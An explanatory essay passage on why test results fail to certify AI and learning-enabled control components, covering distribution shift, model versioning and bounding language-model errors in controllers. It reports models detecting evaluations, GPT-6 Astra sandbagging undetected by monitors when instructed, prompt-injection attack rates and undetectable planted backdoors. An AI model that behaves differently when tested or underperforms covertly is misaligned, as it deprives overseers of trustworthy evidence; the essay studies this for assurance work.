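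A failure rate also means little when an attacker chooses the inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts, if the attempts were independent and equally effective. OpenAI therefore also tests whether attackers that adapt to the model's answers can talk it into giving harmful help, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. These attackers differ from the ones used in training, which makes the test a better measure of resistance to unfamiliar attacks, though it still covers only the attackers that OpenAI thought to build.

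### When deployment changes the inputs

The 0.1% bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of ordinary requests and on 5% of requests containing two conflicting instructions. If such requests make up 0.1% of the tests, the overall failure rate is 0.015%, and there is a 64% chance that 3,000 runs will all pass. If a customer then uses the same model for work in which 10% of requests contain a conflict, the failure rate rises to 0.51%.

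Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe the missing condition as an assumption of "no distribution shift", meaning that the system must meet the same distribution of data in use as in testing. If the mix of requests changes, evaluators can test each kind separately and recombine the results, as with bright and dark images of the taxiway, but only for kinds that somebody has listed.

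Published safety tests seldom try to match real use. OpenAI builds many of its tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Hard cases are useful for comparing models, but a score on them does not bound the failure rate in any particular deployment. The deployment can also change quickly. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and, before the end of the month, added an appendix on always-on agents that run on the same model.

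Replacing one learning component can also change the inputs of the others, as with the care-home robot's planner. An ordinary contract would still cover the other components as long as the new inputs satisfied its assumption, but a failure rate measured on the old inputs gives no guarantee for the new ones. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the system around it behaves correctly.

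### Certificates for earlier versions

Test results describe the version tested, and small changes can matter a great deal. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of the model that share a checkpoint but have different safeguards. One benchmark consisted of requests for help evading biological screening. An early variant rarely refused them when the external classifiers were switched off. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI and, in less than three weeks, received an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so the early result did not describe what the public would use. Still, a certificate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" would have been ambiguous unless it specified the exact configuration.

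OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra. With 75 days to test each version, a tester would need 40,000 runs a day, all without failure, to show a failure rate below one in a million. A large developer could probably manage this, but few of its customers could. Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning a component's contract and updating it when the model, its training data or the conditions of use change. The customer then at least knows when a certificate has expired.

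An agent that stores notes from earlier work can also change its behavior without any update, because it responds to its history as well as to the latest request. If every test starts with an empty memory, the results cover only the agent's first task. Testing after a month of simulated work would help, but a single misleading note could affect all later runs, so the tester could not count them as independent.

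### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a search for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. The activations suggested that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. They clearly indicated suspicion in 6.8% of individual turns, but in nearly all of those turns the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic judged the rate low enough that, together with other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model's behaviour in unusual cases.

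A customer without access to the model's activations can observe only what it writes. According to Forkast, the safety lab Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested for alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested or mention it less often.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 29% of 3,000 clean runs as tests. If the other 2,130 runs are typical of real use, they still support a bound of about 0.14% on the failure rate. If the model recognised every test, the runs would support no bound, but an outsider would see the same clean record.

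There is some evidence that models can exploit this. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on evaluations, the model did so without its monitors noticing. This does not show that the model underperforms unprompted. Six days after publishing the model's card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account. Test results can also become less convincing later. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

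Tests that replay real work are harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement, but it does not bound the failure rate for a customer with different tasks.

Even perfectly realistic tests can miss hidden behaviour. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

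### A language model as a bounded disturbance

Control engineers often handle unpredictable components by treating their errors as disturbances. Du and Chan apply this idea to language models. In their design, the model is a slow supervisor that adjusts a target or a limit every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with a stability proof runs the physical system. They treat a slow reply from the model as a delay, a failed call as a lost message, and a wrong answer as a disturbance. When a call fails, the controller keeps its previous setting.

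Suppose a heating controller halves a room's deviation from the ideal temperature at every step, and errors in the model's chosen target add at most 1 degree per step. If the room starts at the ideal temperature, the deviation never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 degrees. Control theorists call this input-to-state stability, which means that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations. The designer needs to know how large the model's errors can be, but not why the model makes them.

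Du and Chan present this as a design template rather than a theorem because each method they survey relies on its own assumptions. The main obstacle to applying it is that a language model's error "is not yet a bounded disturbance". A model can be confident and wrong, so its probabilities do not show how large the error might be. They call finding a bound on this error the most important open theoretical problem in the field.

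A bound that holds with high probability on each call can still fail over many calls. If the error exceeds 1 degree in 0.1% of calls and the controller makes one call a minute, the chance of at least one such error in a day is 76%. Du and Chan consider conformal prediction the most direct route to probabilistic bounds. This method uses past examples to estimate how uncertain a planner is, so that the planner can ask for help when several options remain plausible. But the method normally assumes that new cases resemble the past ones, so it fails under the same changes of input as any other test.

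For now, then, something outside the model has to enforce the bound. In the heating example, a line of code could restrict the target to between 18 and 22 degrees. If the ideal target is also in that range, the error can never exceed 4 degrees, whatever the model outputs. More elaborate filters change a command as little as possible while keeping a vehicle or robot within a safe region. Du and Chan find that the surviving guarantee depends mainly on how directly the model acts:

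| What the model does | Example | What protects the system |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a design before deployment | LLM4PLC, which writes code for industrial controllers | Conventional verification of the finished code |
| Supervises during operation | SayCan, which chooses among a robot's skills | A check on each choice, and the controller below |
| Controls actions directly | RT-2, which issues robot commands | Almost nothing formal, unless engineers add a filter |

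The checks vary in strength even within a row. SayCan, for example, filters the language model's choices using a learned estimate of which skills are feasible, and that estimate needs its own certificate.

A limit on the model's output is not always enough either. Du and Chan's argument requires that a bounded error in a setting cause a bounded error in the controller's command. This holds for a target temperature but can fail if the model sets a gain, because the resulting error is multiplied by the signal and grows with it. In the amplifier loop, for example, a supervisor that sets one factor slightly too high can make signals grow without limit, so someone has to analyse the whole loop to set the filter's limit correctly. Switching between controllers is also risky, since a system that is stable under each of two controllers can become unstable when a supervisor alternates between them.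 Du and Chan report that this case remains largely unanalysed for language models.

### Assumptions that researchers leave out

Researchers who publish guarantees for physical systems with neural components seldom state what those components must satisfy. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime monitoring, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They gave each assumption one or more labels, half of which concerned the form or accuracy of the system's mathematical model. Only about 4% of the labels concerned the architecture or behaviour of a neural network, and 8.5% concerned sensing or perception.

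The few explicit assumptions about the networks typically described properties from training, such as a bounded slope. Most papers with neural components treated the network as an ordinary function that happened to be smooth enough for the proof. Li and colleagues point out that when a guarantee proved this way fails, nobody can tell whether the network was responsible. Two controllers that both use a network may rely on different properties that neither paper mentions.

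People assigned the survey's labels by hand and may have put some assumptions about neural networks under the broad label for mathematical models. Page limits may also have led researchers to omit conditions they had checked. The corpus ends in 2024, so it mostly covers networks smaller than the language models now entering control systems. The missing properties are even harder to establish for those language models.

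Li and colleagues ask researchers to report slope bounds, calibration errors and the conditions under which a network should work. For guarantees that rest on data, they recommend two separate numbers, how often the guarantee may fail during operation and how likely it was that unrepresentative data would make that first number too low. The result from the 3,000 clean runs already includes both, at 0.1% and 5% respectively. Li and colleagues also suggest benchmarks that replace only the neural component, to show whether a guarantee depends on the particular network.
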